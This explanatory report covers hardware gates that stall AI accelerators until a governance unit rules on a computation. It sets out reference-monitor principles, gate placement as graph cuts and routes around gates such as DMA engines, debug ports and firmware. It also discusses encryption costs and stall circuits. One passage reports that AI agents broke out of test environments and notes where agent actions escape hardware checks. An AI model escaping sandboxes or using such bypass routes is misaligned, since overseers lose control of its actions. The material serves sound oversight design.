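# Hardware gates that halt a processor until a governance unit allows or blocks the computation

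## What a governance gate is and what it must guarantee

A hardware governance gate is circuitry that holds back an operation on a computer chip until a separate unit decides whether to allow or block it. The chip is called the host processor. In discussions of AI, it is usually an accelerator, a chip such as a graphics processing unit (GPU) that performs the large parallel calculations AI needs. The separate unit, which can be a circuit or a processor, is called the governance unit, and its decision is called the verdict. Most proposals for such gates come from people who want limits on AI training, or licences for it, that the chips' owner cannot switch off in software.

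No AI accelerator on sale appears to contain a complete gate of this kind. The evidence on how one would behave comes from processors that check every instruction, security checks that devices run at start-up, and designs that researchers proposed for AI chips between 2024 and 2026.

### One request from start to finish

Programs normally submit work to a GPU as kernels, small programs that the GPU runs in thousands of parallel copies. To multiply two large matrices, for example, a program submits a kernel along with the size of the job and the memory addresses of the data, rather than submitting each sum separately. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026) simulated ways of slowing AI down and tested them on kernels for matrix multiplication and for attention, the step in which a language model relates the words of a text to one another.

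The submission travels over a bus, a set of wires shared by parts of the machine, to registers, the small, fast stores inside a processor. Without a gate, the kernel's first instructions would then automatically enter the pipeline on a tick of the clock, the steady electrical pulse that sets the pace for the chip's circuits. A pipeline handles several instructions at once, like an assembly line. One stage fetches an instruction, the next decodes it, and later stages carry it out and store the result.

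Before the kernel's first instruction starts, the gate withholds the start signal and sends the governance unit a description of the kernel. While the check is pending, the host processor either does other work or stalls, meaning it stops advancing but keeps its state. The governance unit compares the description with its rules and returns a verdict. If the verdict is allow, the gate passes the start signal and the kernel runs as usual, only later. If the verdict is block, the gate discards the submission and the multiplication never happens.

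A designer could put the gate around a different operation, such as the memory write, which stores a value where other parts of the machine can read it. *Computation Is Not Authority* (Das, 2026), an individual's draft proposal with no standing as a standard, places the gate further downstream, at payments, tool calls and data leaving an accelerator. In that scheme, a machine may compute and queue an act, but the act has no effect until a protected unit has validated it and a separate check at the exit has confirmed the authority for it.

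Because a gate has to hold at every moment, the terms "reset" and "firmware" also matter. A reset is a signal that forces circuits back to a known starting state. Firmware is the low-level code that runs a device's components. Petrie and Aarne (2025) explain in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that devices with a feature called Secure Boot run only firmware with the manufacturer's cryptographic signature.

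### The reference monitor

Computer scientists worked out most of what such a check must guarantee half a century ago, while working on a different problem. The US Air Force wanted to process classified and unclassified work on the same computers, for users with different clearances. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported an expert panel's findings on how to do this. The panel was worried about malicious users who were authorized to log in and write programs, and who would use those programs to take control of the operating system.

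The panel's remedy was the reference monitor, the idea that something should check every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what that program may do. One can picture the list as a table in which each row is a user or program, each column is something it might try to reach, and each cell holds the permitted actions, such as read, write or execute.

Anderson required any mechanism that implements this idea to be tamper proof, always invoked, and small enough for people to analyse and test completely. It must be tamper proof because a check that an attacker can alter is worthless. If designers suspend the check for some programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must also be tamper proof and small enough to analyse. The size limit is necessary because attacking a system cannot prove it safe. Every known "tiger team", a group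 that tries to break into a system to test it, had succeeded, and Anderson noted that if one had failed, people still would not have known how secure the system was.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes a simple circuit between a processor and its memory, with a register that holds two numbers. One is the lowest address a program may use, and the other is how far beyond it the program may go. With 5,000 and 1,000 in the register, the program can reach only the thousand or so locations from 5,000 upwards. This circuit is a small gate, but it protects nothing if the program can load new numbers into the register. The hardware therefore adds a one-bit flag, and only software that runs with the flag on may change the numbers. The hardware must then protect the flag too. Any governance gate has the same problem, because anything that can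 change its rules is part of the gate and also needs protection.

Anderson's example of failure was a commercial machine with such a register, the HIS 635 running the GCOS III operating system. The register confined user programs to their own memory, but they had to call the operating system to read or write files, and most of the operating system ran in a state where the hardware suspended the check. Even if the operating system is counted as the check in that state, it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many for anyone to analyse completely, and several penetration exercises had already succeeded against it. An accelerator would have the same flaw if its management firmware could start kernels without passing through the gate.

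The 1972 model also assumes reliable identification of users, protected communications, working hardware and adequate physical security. These assumptions do not carry over well to a gate on an AI chip. Physical security may even work against the gate, because the party being restricted can be the one that owns the building and controls access to it.

### Complete mediation and fail-safe defaults

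Saltzer and Schroeder made constant checking a design principle called complete mediation, which requires every access to every object to be checked for authority, including during initialisation, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. A gate must therefore keep the processor halted from the moment of reset, before any firmware loads. The principle also requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and a system that reuses old decisions to save time must update them whenever permissions change. This matters on accelerators, where checking every kernel takes time and it is tempting to approve a kernel once and let it run again unchecked. Jungwirth (2021), in *Aberdeen Architecture*, instead proposes checking every processor instruction, though this was a concept with only limited simulation behind it.

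Their other relevant principle is fail-safe defaults, which they credit to E. Glaser in 1965 (Glaser later chaired Anderson's panel). It holds that access should be denied unless a rule permits it, because people are more likely to notice the mistakes this causes. Suppose whoever writes the rules forgets a type of kernel. If the rules list what may run, the gate blocks the forgotten kernel, its user complains, and somebody corrects the list. If the rules list what may not run, the kernel runs and quite possibly nobody ever finds out.

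The same reasoning applies when the governance unit doesn't respond. Without a valid verdict, a gate can either block the operation, which is called failing closed, or let it through, which is called failing open. Das insists that a timeout, a network failure or uncertainty must never be treated as permission.

Failing closed creates security problems as well as commercial ones. Saltzer and Schroeder list unauthorised denial of use as one of three basic kinds of security violation, alongside unauthorised release and modification of information. A false block, which stops work that the rules permit, looks much the same to the person whose job has stopped. Anyone who could trigger false blocks at will could shut down a data centre. Petrie and Aarne therefore include infrequent false positives among their design goals.

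### Three claims that people run together

The claim that a hardware gate would "work" can mean three things, and evidence for one is almost no evidence for the other two. The first is that the gate is non-bypassable, so no operation within its scope can take effect without crossing it. The second is that the verdicts are correct, so the governance unit allows what the rules permit and blocks what they forbid. The third is that the authority behind the rules is legitimate.

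The reference monitor addresses only bypass. It enforces the table, whose contents Anderson leaves to "an external authority". Petrie and Aarne's list of design goals is more useful for distinguishing the claims. Resistance to attack and the ability to control the accelerator affect whether anyone can bypass the gate. Access to data about the workload and a low rate of false positives affect the verdict. Two further goals concern legitimacy. Rules should change only when enough of the designated stakeholders approve, and the system should contain no back doors for secret surveillance or control.

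A gate can enforce its rules perfectly and still allow dangerous computation. For example, a gate might cap the computation a training run may use. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, typically needs less than 1% of the computation used in the original training. A fine-tuning run that made a model more dangerous could therefore stay well under the cap, and the gate would allow it without malfunctioning or being bypassed.

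A gate's legitimacy can change without any change to its circuit, because it depends on who sets the rules. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) allows for rules set by anyone from the chip's owner alone to a quorum of states. An owner who sets the rules can use the gate to make promises that others can verify, while a foreign government that sets them can veto the owner's computations. Ansari argues that remote control over chips would give the few states that produce them, above all the United States, leverage that importing countries will resist, and that better engineering alone cannot settle the matter. If anything, better engineering raises the stakes, since a gate that nobody can avoid will enforce an abusive rule as reliably as a sensible one.

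### How the idea reached AI chips

Export controls were the main way to govern AI hardware before anyone proposed a gate in this form. They restrict where a chip may go but, as Ansari notes, provide no way to verify what its owner does with it afterwards.

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, a short memo from August 2024, proposed putting the check on the device itself. Petrie and colleagues credit the original concept to David "davidad" Dalrymple. Two requirements together distinguish the memo from other proposals. First, there must be "no technically viable means to bypass the check", even by sophisticated physical tampering, without leaving the chip permanently inoperable. Second, decision-makers must be able to change the rules without new hardware, so the memo proposes a secure processor that can run general-purpose programs to decide what complies. Possible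 rules include caps on the size of a training run and a requirement to hold an unexpired licence. One suggested component is an interlock through which instructions must pass on their way to the main processor.

The first demand is Anderson's, extended to attackers with laboratory equipment. The second is hard to reconcile with Anderson's requirement that the mechanism be small, because a processor that can run any compliance program, and accept new ones later, is much harder to analyse completely than a fixed circuit. One approach is to keep the gate tiny and fixed and put all the flexibility in the governance unit. That makes it easier to show that no computation passes the gate without a verdict, but it does not make the verdict any more reliable. An attacker who can install false rules in the governance unit does not need to bypass the gate, so the update mechanism deserves as much suspicion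 as the circuitry.

The idea became less strict as more people worked on it. In the 2025 version by Petrie and colleagues, a "guarantee processor" sits between the AI chip and the outside world. It mainly lets users prove claims about what the chip has done, and enforcing rules is optional. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some variant is feasible, but expect early versions to compromise on security and on how sophisticated the rules can be. Hardware security researchers and policy specialists had already met at a workshop in August 2024. The resulting report, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), left tampering, privacy and cost as open problems.

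### How ready the technology is

The 2024 memo expressed hope for compelling prototypes by the end of 2025. Ansari's survey, dated April 2026, suggests that the field had not produced them. It sorts 20 mechanisms by function (monitoring, verification or enforcement), with seven under enforcement, and rates each on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" mechanisms have working prototypes or products. "Near-term" mechanisms still need engineering but no basic research. Those rated "requires R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones have no clear route to being built.

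| Enforcement mechanism | Rating by Ansari |
|---|---|
| Cloud providers refuse or limit access | Currently deployable |
| Limits on networking between chips | Near-term for external limits on cluster size; speculative on the chip |
| Off-switches inside the chip | Requires R&D |
| Remote slowdown or disablement | Requires R&D technically; speculative politically |
| Export controls | Currently deployable |
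| Licensing of large computations | Currently deployable for reporting; requires R&D where hardware enforces it |
| Controls on chipmaking equipment and factories | Currently deployable for monitoring and equipment restrictions; near-term for a full regime |

The mechanisms in the table that are deployable today all act on companies, customers or shipments. Those that resemble a gate, in which the chip itself blocks computation, are all rated "requires R&D" or lower. Ansari based these ratings on a review of published work and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed, so an unpublished prototype could be further along. Commercial material barely changes this assessment. BRIK64's *Hardware that says no* advertises a coprocessor that returns allow or block before an AI system's action reaches the host, but the product exists only as software and a concept for silicon. BRIK64 also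 says it would not protect against a compromised operating system or an attacker with physical access.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in governance hardware would displace other chips in frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts active work on them. Ansari quotes an earlier estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for sufficiently wide deployment. The two ranges are close, but Aarne contributed to both, so they are hardly independent.

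Ma and colleagues agree that enforcement has mostly not gone beyond policy proposals, but they also question whether allow-or-block is the right form of control. A binary verdict requires someone to separate safe work from unsafe, and they doubt that anyone can do this cleanly when an AI system's intentions are opaque. They would rather slow the chip to varying degrees. In their simulations of an Nvidia A100, a data-centre GPU, cutting certain memory resources to an eighth reduced performance by up to 80% and required fewer than about 10,000 added flip-flops (circuits that each store one bit). Their objection to a binary verdict is fair, but throttling does not solve the problem of bypass. They assume that no adversary can alter the circuitry on the chip, and their throttle still needs a trigger that an attacker can neither forge nor intercept.

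## Where the gate must sit so that no path goes round it

On a chip, meeting Anderson's "always invoked" requirement depends on the wiring. An engineer can check it by drawing the machine as a graph, with each component as a node and an arrow from one node to another wherever the first can send data or commands to the second. Sources are the nodes where the controlled work enters, and effects are the nodes where it does whatever the rules exist to control. A set of gates on the arrows is non-bypassable if every route from a source to an effect crosses at least one of them. Graph theorists call such a set a cut.

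A proposed set of gates fails if any path of ungated arrows leads from a source to an effect. This is easy to check on a complete graph, but drawing a complete graph is hard. It must include arrows for commands as well as data, because a component that commands another to write to memory causes that write. It must also include arrows that exist only during start-up, recovery or repair. An attacker with the right tools can add connections that the designers did not include, which is why proposals for AI chips pair the gate with a tamper-resistant enclosure.

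### A small example

Suppose a server's main processor (CPU) sends work to an accelerator with one core, and the rules limit what may enter the accelerator's memory. The obvious route runs from the CPU through the core to memory, so the designer puts a gate on the core's writes.

But the accelerator also has a direct-memory-access (DMA) engine, a circuit that copies blocks of data for the core. The core can order the DMA engine to write, and those writes reach memory without passing the gate. A second gate, between the DMA engine and memory, closes that route. In this machine, the CPU can also write to memory through the debug port, a connection that engineers use to inspect and change a chip's state when they look for faults. The cut therefore needs a third gate.

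| Arrows with gates | Routes still open |
|---|---|
| Core → memory | CPU → core → DMA engine → memory; CPU → debug port → memory |
| Core → memory; DMA engine → memory | CPU → debug port → memory |
| Core → memory; DMA engine → memory; debug port → memory | None |
| CPU → core; CPU → debug port | None |

The two gates in the last row cover every route, because the core's own writes and its orders to the DMA engine both start with something the CPU sent to the core. No cut is smaller with this wiring. By Menger's theorem, from graph theory, the smallest cut has as many arrows as the largest number of routes that share no arrow. Here that number is two, with one route through the core and one through the debug port.

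For a single gate to be enough, the designer has to change the wiring. One option is to disable the debug port permanently before selling the chip, which leaves the path from CPU to core as the only way in. Another is to make the core, the DMA engine and the debug port all write through one memory controller, and put the gate between that controller and the memory.

A gate close to the effect, such as one beside the memory, protects against sources of instructions that the designer overlooked. For example, the accelerator might also load firmware from its own storage chip, and this firmware might be able to make the core write to memory. Those writes bypass the gates beside the CPU but still cross the gates beside the memory, which cover every way in. A gate close to the source, such as one beside the CPU, helps when the designer has overlooked an effect. If the core can send data straight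 out over a network link, the data never crosses the gates beside the memory, but the gates beside the CPU can still hold back the work that would have sent it.

Real accelerators have many more data paths. Petrie and Aarne note that NVIDIA lets other companies' devices use DMA to reach a GPU's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory close to the processor. Each NVIDIA GPU also reportedly contains 10 to 40 small management cores, and the GPU System Processor, which runs on some of them, can reach everything in the GPU, including the memory controllers. Petrie and Aarne mention these features as things a governance unit might use, but each could also provide a way round a gate elsewhere on the chip. Manufacturers can close some of these routes. In 2025, for example, NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode, which isolates a customer's work, blocked DMA from third-party devices.

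### Four positions compared

A designer could put the gate inside the processor's pipeline, at its memory, at the queue where kernels wait to start, or at the network interface.

| Position | Information available | What the gate can hold back | What escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the pipeline | Single instructions and the values they use | One instruction | DMA copies and work on other cores |
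| At memory | Addresses and data, including a model's weights | A read or a write | Calculation on data already in the processor, or inside the memory itself |
| At the kernel queue | The kernel, the size of the job and the addresses of its data | The start of a kernel | Whatever a kernel does once it is running, and kernels that start by another route |
| At the network interface | Traffic between servers | A message | Work that fits inside one server or rack |

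A gate in the pipeline gives the finest control, since it can stop an instruction before the result becomes a lasting part of the machine's state. Jungwirth's proposal to check every instruction belongs here. But a single multiplication gives almost no evidence of a program's purpose, and the gate has to exist in many copies. Petrie and Aarne count 192 streaming multiprocessors, the blocks that run kernels, on an NVIDIA Blackwell chip. Each would need a gate, because a computation could avoid the check by running on a block without one.

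Memory is more informative. A large model's weights constantly move between HBM and the processor, so a governance unit with access to them could check a developer's claims about the model's architecture. A program can keep calculating with values already in the processor's registers, but a large model doesn't fit there, so blocking memory soon stalls the computation. This may become harder because memory makers, including Samsung, are trying to put processors inside HBM. Petrie and Aarne consider these processors a promising place for governance logic, but the processors would also let some calculations run without the data leaving the memory, where a gate between the memory and the main chip would miss them.

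A gate at the kernel queue checks whole jobs, which are easier to compare with a rule than single instructions or memory addresses. Petrie and Aarne add that watching the kernels helps only if the accelerator can be relied on to execute them as submitted. New work can also go unchecked when a running kernel launches others without going back to the CPU, as some GPUs allow, or when a kernel stays active for a long time and collects more work from memory under one verdict. The designer can send kernels launched on the GPU through the same gate and limit how long any kernel runs before it needs a fresh verdict.

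A gate on the network can observe how accelerators work together, which is mostly not possible from the other positions. This matters because each accelerator in a large training run may, on its own, appear to be doing ordinary matrix multiplications. But a lot of traffic never reaches the network interface, so a gate there would miss it.

According to the technology reseller WWT, Ethernet traffic between racks in NVIDIA's Vera Rubin systems goes through a BlueField-4 data processing unit (DPU), a network device with its own processors. GPUs in the same rack exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between GPUs, and that traffic never crosses a DPU. Some data centres join racks for training with InfiniBand, a different kind of network with its own network cards. Software on the DPU still gathers metadata about the InfiniBand traffic, but the traffic itself doesn't pass through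 the DPU. A gate on the BlueField-4 could therefore cut off a program from the internet but miss a training run spread across several racks over InfiniBand.

The BlueField Astra feature narrows this gap. According to NVIDIA, the DPU controls the policies of the network between accelerators, while customers' data moves through a separate network card whose management functions customers cannot reach. A governance unit on the DPU could therefore plausibly refuse a connection, but it could not hold back a particular message on a connection it had permitted.

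### The flexHEG interlock

In their proposed flexHEG design, Petrie and Aarne simplify the gate's placement by making the interlock the only path by which data and instructions enter the accelerator. The governance unit can monitor and control what passes through it. The accelerator can then be a black box. Nobody has to find and trust every DMA engine inside, because those engines can only work with material that came through the interlock. This also makes the design easier to adapt to a new accelerator and lets the manufacturer share less about how its chip works.

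The black box has a drawback that Petrie and Aarne don't dwell on. An interlock at the entrance checks work before it runs, so it has the same weakness as the two gates beside the CPU in the small example. Any firmware that the accelerator holds from the start is a source behind the gate. Designers would have to make that firmware unchangeable or load it through the interlock too.

Petrie and Aarne list four possible placements:

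- a block of circuitry on the accelerator's own die, the piece of silicon that carries the processor
- a chiplet, a small separate die that sits near the main one
- part of the HBM
- a separate component that works as a network relay or switch

The closer the interlock is to the processor, the more data it has to handle. For an NVIDIA H100 GPU, Petrie and Aarne give about 3 terabytes per second (TB/s) to and from its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), 900 gigabytes per second (GB/s) over NVLink, and 128 GB/s over PCIe, the connection that leads to the wider network. An interlock at the memory would have to handle more than 23 times as much data per second as one at the PCIe connection. It would also have to fit into scarce space, because the layout around the processor affects how quickly memory responds.

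The interlock could slow the whole accelerator if it falls behind, and newer accelerators may require a faster one. A device beside the data path avoids this problem, but it can only take measurements. One existing flexHEG prototype, for example, takes high-resolution readings of power use, which can help identify a workload but cannot block it. The server's management module would be fairly easy to swap for a governance version, but it also sits off the main data path, and Petrie and Aarne warn that an attacker may find it easier to feed false data to a device there.

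Replacing or reprogramming the network interface controller (NIC), the component that connects a server to the rest of the data centre, looks more practical. A modern NIC such as NVIDIA's ConnectX-8 already has programmable processors and encryption circuits, and handles up to 800 gigabits per second (100 GB/s). Amazon fits its own NICs in NVIDIA's NVL72 racks, and its Nitro system uses the NIC as a security boundary between customers' virtual machines. Third parties might therefore be able to build a NIC-based flexHEG without the GPU maker's help. The largest cloud companies would probably resist, because their own network hardware and protocols would be expensive to replace.

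A new NIC alone does not meet the interlock's definition, because kernels normally come from a CPU in the same server and other GPUs send data over NVLink, and neither has to pass through the NIC. The designer would also need to put the CPU and the linked GPUs inside the protected boundary. Petrie and Aarne allow several accelerators in one enclosure, which would deal with NVLink. But the designer would then have to close every other way into the CPU, from local disks to the management module, and the CPU could still generate new kernels from a program that the interlock had already let in. The retrofit is quicker to deploy than a new chip, but the set of paths it must block is larger and harder to check.

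### Encryption and what it costs

The interlock can also encrypt data that leaves the enclosure, so that nobody can read or alter it on the way to another accelerator. This creates a further gate, because whoever controls the keys controls which accelerators can work together.

In Petrie and Aarne's protocol, the operator first declares which devices may send data to which. Each device's governance unit then asks an external governance system for permission to send data to its listed partners, and receives an approval certificate with the partners' public keys. The unit then generates a random key for its outgoing data and sends that key, encrypted, only to the approved partners. An accelerator not on the list might still receive the traffic, but could not read it. In a decentralised version, the governance unit looks up the public keys in a local table and needs no outside approval.

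Network switches that do calculations on the data passing through them would also have to join the scheme and hold keys. A more serious weakness is that each sender uses one key for all its partners, to save work. An attacker who compromises one partner can therefore read that sender's traffic or forge messages from it. Petrie and Aarne suggest that senders occasionally sign a summary of what they have sent with a private key that the partners do not hold, which would reduce the risk of forgery but not of eavesdropping.

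They estimate the cost of encryption as a share of an H100's computing power. The method they assume is AES-256-GCM, which encrypts data and also detects changes to it. AES-256 puts the data through 14 rounds of about four operations each, which they round to 50 operations per byte. Detecting changes adds about half as much again, for a total of 75. They then divide the operations needed each second by the H100's capacity, 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit integers. For NVLink:

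(900 × 10⁹ × 75) ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 3.4%

| Connection | Traffic | Operations needed per second | Share of H100 capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 3,000 GB/s | 2.25 × 10¹⁴ | 11.4% |
| NVLink | 900 GB/s | 6.75 × 10¹³ | 3.4% |
| PCIe | 128 GB/s | 9.6 × 10¹² | 0.48% |

Petrie and Aarne's formula for PCIe mistakenly uses the memory bandwidth of 3,000 GB/s, which would give 11%. Their stated result of about 0.5% is still correct, because the right bandwidth, 128 GB/s, gives 0.48%.

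These are order-of-magnitude estimates, and dedicated circuits could do better than the general-purpose operations they count. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that a cost increase of 1–2% would be tolerable in typical scenarios, 5% if regulations require it, and 20% with high-level political or corporate support. These percentages measure cost rather than computing power, but if the two shares are close, encrypting PCIe traffic would be easy to accept, encrypting NVLink traffic would probably require regulation, and encrypting HBM traffic would need unusually strong support.

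Delay is less of a worry than throughput. The hardware can do the AES part of the calculation in advance, because it doesn't depend on the data, and then combine the result with the data in one quick step. NICs that encrypt at 100 GB/s come close to the PCIe figure, but can handle only a ninth of NVLink's traffic and a thirtieth of HBM's. If the interlock cannot keep up, Petrie and Aarne suggest checking the authenticity of a pseudo-random sample of the data, which takes far less computation but gives only partial protection.

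### Gates on outside effects

Some designs let the computation run but guard its output. A prominent commercial example is NVIDIA's Open Agent Safety Platform, announced on 28 September 2026. It is for AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. *NVIDIA Open Agent Safety Platform* (NVIDIA, 2026) gives as the motive reports from several AI labs that agents had broken out of their test environments and reached systems that should have been off limits.

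The platform has two layers. The first, OpenShell, is open-source software that runs each agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the files, credentials and network addresses the agent can use. The second, Sentry, is security software that runs on the BlueField-4, which is separate from the CPU that runs the agent. Abinaya (2026) reports in *NVIDIA Launches Open Agent Safety Platform With 100 Industry Partners* that Sentry is an extra for organisations that need more protection. Without Sentry, the platform enforces its limits in software.

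According to NVIDIA (2026), in *Inside NVIDIA Sentry*, Sentry enforces access policies and controls "the agent's only path to the model". It therefore does more than monitor, although the term "out-of-band watchdog", used in a news report carried in Slashdot's *Nvidia Unveils AI Agent Safety Platform With Hardware-Based Watchdog* (2026), might suggest otherwise. Part of Sentry, a gateway called DOCA Tower, sits between the agent and the outside and inspects traffic in both directions. An AI-generated summary at the top of NVIDIA's post adds that the gateway evaluates requests against policy rules, and that AI classifiers examine the agent's communications either inline or out of band.

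Sentry is a gate only when it checks requests inline, holding each one until there is a verdict. An out-of-band check looks at a copy or a record while the request goes ahead, so the most Sentry can do is raise an alarm and cut off the agent to limit the damage. NVIDIA advertises that Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds, but a link running at 800 gigabits per second can carry 100 megabytes in one millisecond.

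Its position also leaves some of an agent's actions uncovered. Cutting the path to the model stops an agent from planning its next step, but a script the agent has already started can keep running on the CPU. If the script deletes local files, no data needs to cross the BlueField-4, so only OpenShell can prevent the deletion. Sentry also doesn't restrict the organisation that runs the agents, which sets the policies and can submit any kernel to its own GPUs. For enforcing limits on AI training against the chips' owner, the platform is mostly useful as evidence that a manufacturer can put enforcement hardware on a busy data path.

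Das's proposal also guards effects but defines a gate more strictly. It is an Internet-Draft that expires on 13 March 2027, and the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, has not endorsed it.

One of its examples is an agent that decides to refund a customer 500 units of currency. The refund starts as a "Candidate Act", a request that has no effect by itself. A protected unit checks details such as the agent's identity, the source of the instruction and the amount. If they are in order, it issues an authority for that particular refund. The payment dispatcher, which Das would call a "Finality Sink", verifies this authority immediately before it sends the money. The act must be technically impossible to complete without this verification, so a firewall or safety classifier does not qualify as a Finality Sink just because it performs checks. This requirement is the cut condition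 applied at the last arrow before the effect.

Das applies the same scheme to accelerators. The GPU finishes its calculation and leaves the output in a protected holding area, either in its own memory or on a DPU. The system then withholds what the output needs to leave, such as permission to transmit or the release of a readable copy. A block verdict at this point keeps the result from getting out, but the computation has already happened.

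Effects are hard to guard because there are so many of them. Das lists tool calls, shell commands, browser actions, database writes, payments and accelerator output, each with its own Finality Sink. Every new tool adds another arrow to the graph. Some existing arrows are also very broad. Das points out that an agent controlling a desktop can open a link in an approved application and end up in an unapproved one. Effects can also be delayed, as when an agent saves a false statement that another agent later retrieves and acts on. A gate beside the kernel queue has far fewer arrows to cover.

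Which kind of gate is better depends on what the rules are meant to prevent. A cap on training has to act on the computation, because a gate at the exit would act only after the developer had trained the model, and a single leak of the weights would then defeat it. A gate meant to stop fraudulent refunds has to be at the payment, because honest and fraudulent refunds are likely to run the same matrix multiplications, and a gate inside the accelerator probably could not tell them apart.

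## How circuitry makes a processor wait for a verdict

Besides being in the right place, a gate must hold an operation until the governance unit allows or blocks it. Engineers usually design such a circuit as a state machine, which is always in one of a few states and moves between them by fixed rules on clock ticks.

### The gate as a state machine

A basic gate needs four states: idle, pending, released and blocked.

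| State | Event | Next state | What the gate does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | The host processor submits an operation | Pending | Copies the request, numbers it and sends it to the governance unit |
| Pending | No valid verdict for this request | Pending | Keeps the operation where it is |
| Pending | Valid allow for this request | Released | Turns on the start signal |
| Pending | Valid block for this request | Blocked | Leaves the start signal off and reports an error |
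| Released | The operation starts | Idle | Erases the request and its verdict |
| Blocked | The host processor receives the error | Idle | Erases the request and its verdict |

The gate ignores a garbled verdict or an allow verdict meant for a different request. A practical gate also needs a time limit on the pending state and a reset that leaves the start signal off.

The release condition for a request *r* and a verdict *v* is:

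commit(*r*) ⇒ valid(*v*) ∧ allow(*v*) ∧ id(*v*) = id(*r*)

An operation commits when its result becomes a lasting part of the machine's state, and it must not commit unless a valid allow verdict for that same operation is present. This rule doesn't require allowed operations to commit, so a gate that never released anything would satisfy it. A designer therefore has to show separately that permitted work eventually runs.

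The condition also depends on the operation staying the same between the check and the release. If the gate approved a kernel and then started whatever was in the host's memory, a program could swap in a different kernel after the check. The gate should therefore start its own copy of the submission, or lock the memory that holds the kernel until the kernel finishes.

Many connections inside chips use AXI, an interface standard from the chip designer Arm that lets a receiver make a request wait. According to Arm's *Learn the architecture* (2022), the sender turns on a signal called VALID when it has something to send, and the receiver turns on READY when it can accept it. The item passes on the first clock tick at which both signals are on. The sender may not wait for READY before turning VALID on, and it must then keep VALID on until the item passes. A gate in the receiver's position can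 therefore hold a request by keeping READY off.

Suppose the host processor submits one kernel as request 7 and later submits another as request 8. The governance unit allows request 7 and blocks request 8.

| Clock cycle | Request 7 | Request 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Idle. The host turns on VALID. | Idle. The host turns on VALID. |
| 2 | Pending. The gate sends the request to the governance unit. READY and the start signal are off. | Pending, as for request 7. |
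| 3 | Pending. No verdict yet. | Pending. No verdict yet. |
| 4 | Pending. An allow for request 7 arrives. | Pending. A block for request 8 arrives. |
| 5 | Released. READY and the start signal turn on. | Blocked. READY turns on with an error, and the start signal stays off. |
| 6 | Idle. The kernel is running. | Idle. The kernel never started. |

The gate turns READY on even for the blocked kernel, because the sender cannot withdraw its request and the host would otherwise wait forever. The gate accepts the request, passes nothing on, and returns an error, much as a memory controller does when a program requests an address it is not allowed to read.

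*TitanCFI* (Parisi, Musa and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar state machine for a processor that uses RISC-V, an open instruction set. It enforces control-flow integrity, a rule that a program may jump only to places its developer intended. For each function call, return or indirect jump, the circuit leaves its idle state and sends a 224-bit record to OpenTitan, a separate security processor on the same chip. It then waits for a completion signal, reads the result, and either raises an alarm or returns to idle. By then the jump has already committed, and the processor stalls mainly when the queue of unchecked records is full. Because the alarm can end the program but cannot undo the jump, the design is strictly a monitor rather than a gate.

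### What each kind of stall leaves running

Withholding READY stops one request at one connection. The processor can keep working until it needs the response, which may be a long time. AXI has separate channels for reads and writes, so reads can continue while the gate holds a write, and a processor can issue new requests before earlier ones have finished. This is mostly an advantage at the kernel queue, because the accelerator can run other approved kernels while one is held, but it means that withholding READY isn't enough to halt the processor itself.

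A designer who can change the processor can halt it more precisely by freezing part of its pipeline. Registers between the pipeline's stages pass each instruction along at every clock tick. If the gate stops one of these registers from updating, the instruction it holds stays in its stage. The gate must freeze the earlier stages too, or the next instruction would overwrite the one that is waiting. Instructions in later stages continue and finish, so the freeze has to come before the stage that writes results. Other cores and the DMA engines also keep running. Parisi and colleagues use this method to stall their processor at its commit stage.

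Stopping a processor's clock freezes every circuit that depends on it, and those circuits keep their contents as long as they have power. The patent *Debug mechanisms for a processor circuit* (2020) describes using this to handle errors. A gate signal disconnects the clock from a processing block. The block halts, but a data store on a separate debug clock can still be read from outside. A governance gate would also have to run separately from the clock it stops, because otherwise it could not restart that clock.

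Anything else with its own clock also keeps running. If a block's clock stops while its VALID signal is on, a neighbour that is still running could accept the same item again at every tick. The designer therefore has to let transfers finish, or isolate the block's outputs, before stopping the clock.

### A read that doesn't finish

All of this requires a processor that the designer can alter or that has an input for stalling it. Many processors have no such input, and a chipmaker that licenses a processor design from another company may not be allowed to add one. US patent 11,875,180, *Systems and methods for stalling host processor* (2024), describes a workaround. Justia's *Patents Examined by Hyun Nam* lists Steven Milburn and Gregory Sullivan as its inventors and Dover Microsystems as its owner.

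In the patent's main example, the host processor's results wait in a queue while separate hardware checks the instructions that produced them. If the queue overflows, results can reach memory unchecked, and an attacker could cause this by running many instructions in quick succession. The host therefore has to stop before the queue is full.

The first measure is to block the VALID or READY signals on the host's connection to memory, which is often enough. But processors keep recently used data and instructions in caches, small memories close to the core. A program whose loop fits in the cache can run for a long time without accessing main memory, so blocking that connection would not stop it.

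If the queue keeps filling, the checking hardware sends an interrupt, a signal that makes a processor stop its current work and fetch instructions from a set address. The designer picks an address that the cache is not allowed to hold, so the host has to read from main memory. The bus leaves that read unfinished, and the host waits until the queue has drained below a lower threshold and the read completes. The instruction it receives can return the host to its earlier work.

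With a queue of 16 places, for example, the hardware might cut off memory at 10 results, send the interrupt at 13, and let the host continue once the queue falls to 6. The queue needs the places above 13 because the host may execute a few more instructions before it responds to the interrupt.

The interrupt must be one that the host's software cannot switch off. To detect a host that doesn't respond properly, the patent also has the hardware check whether the instructions that follow belong to the interrupt's own code. If they don't, it sends a second interrupt, and after that an error signal that can halt or reset the host.

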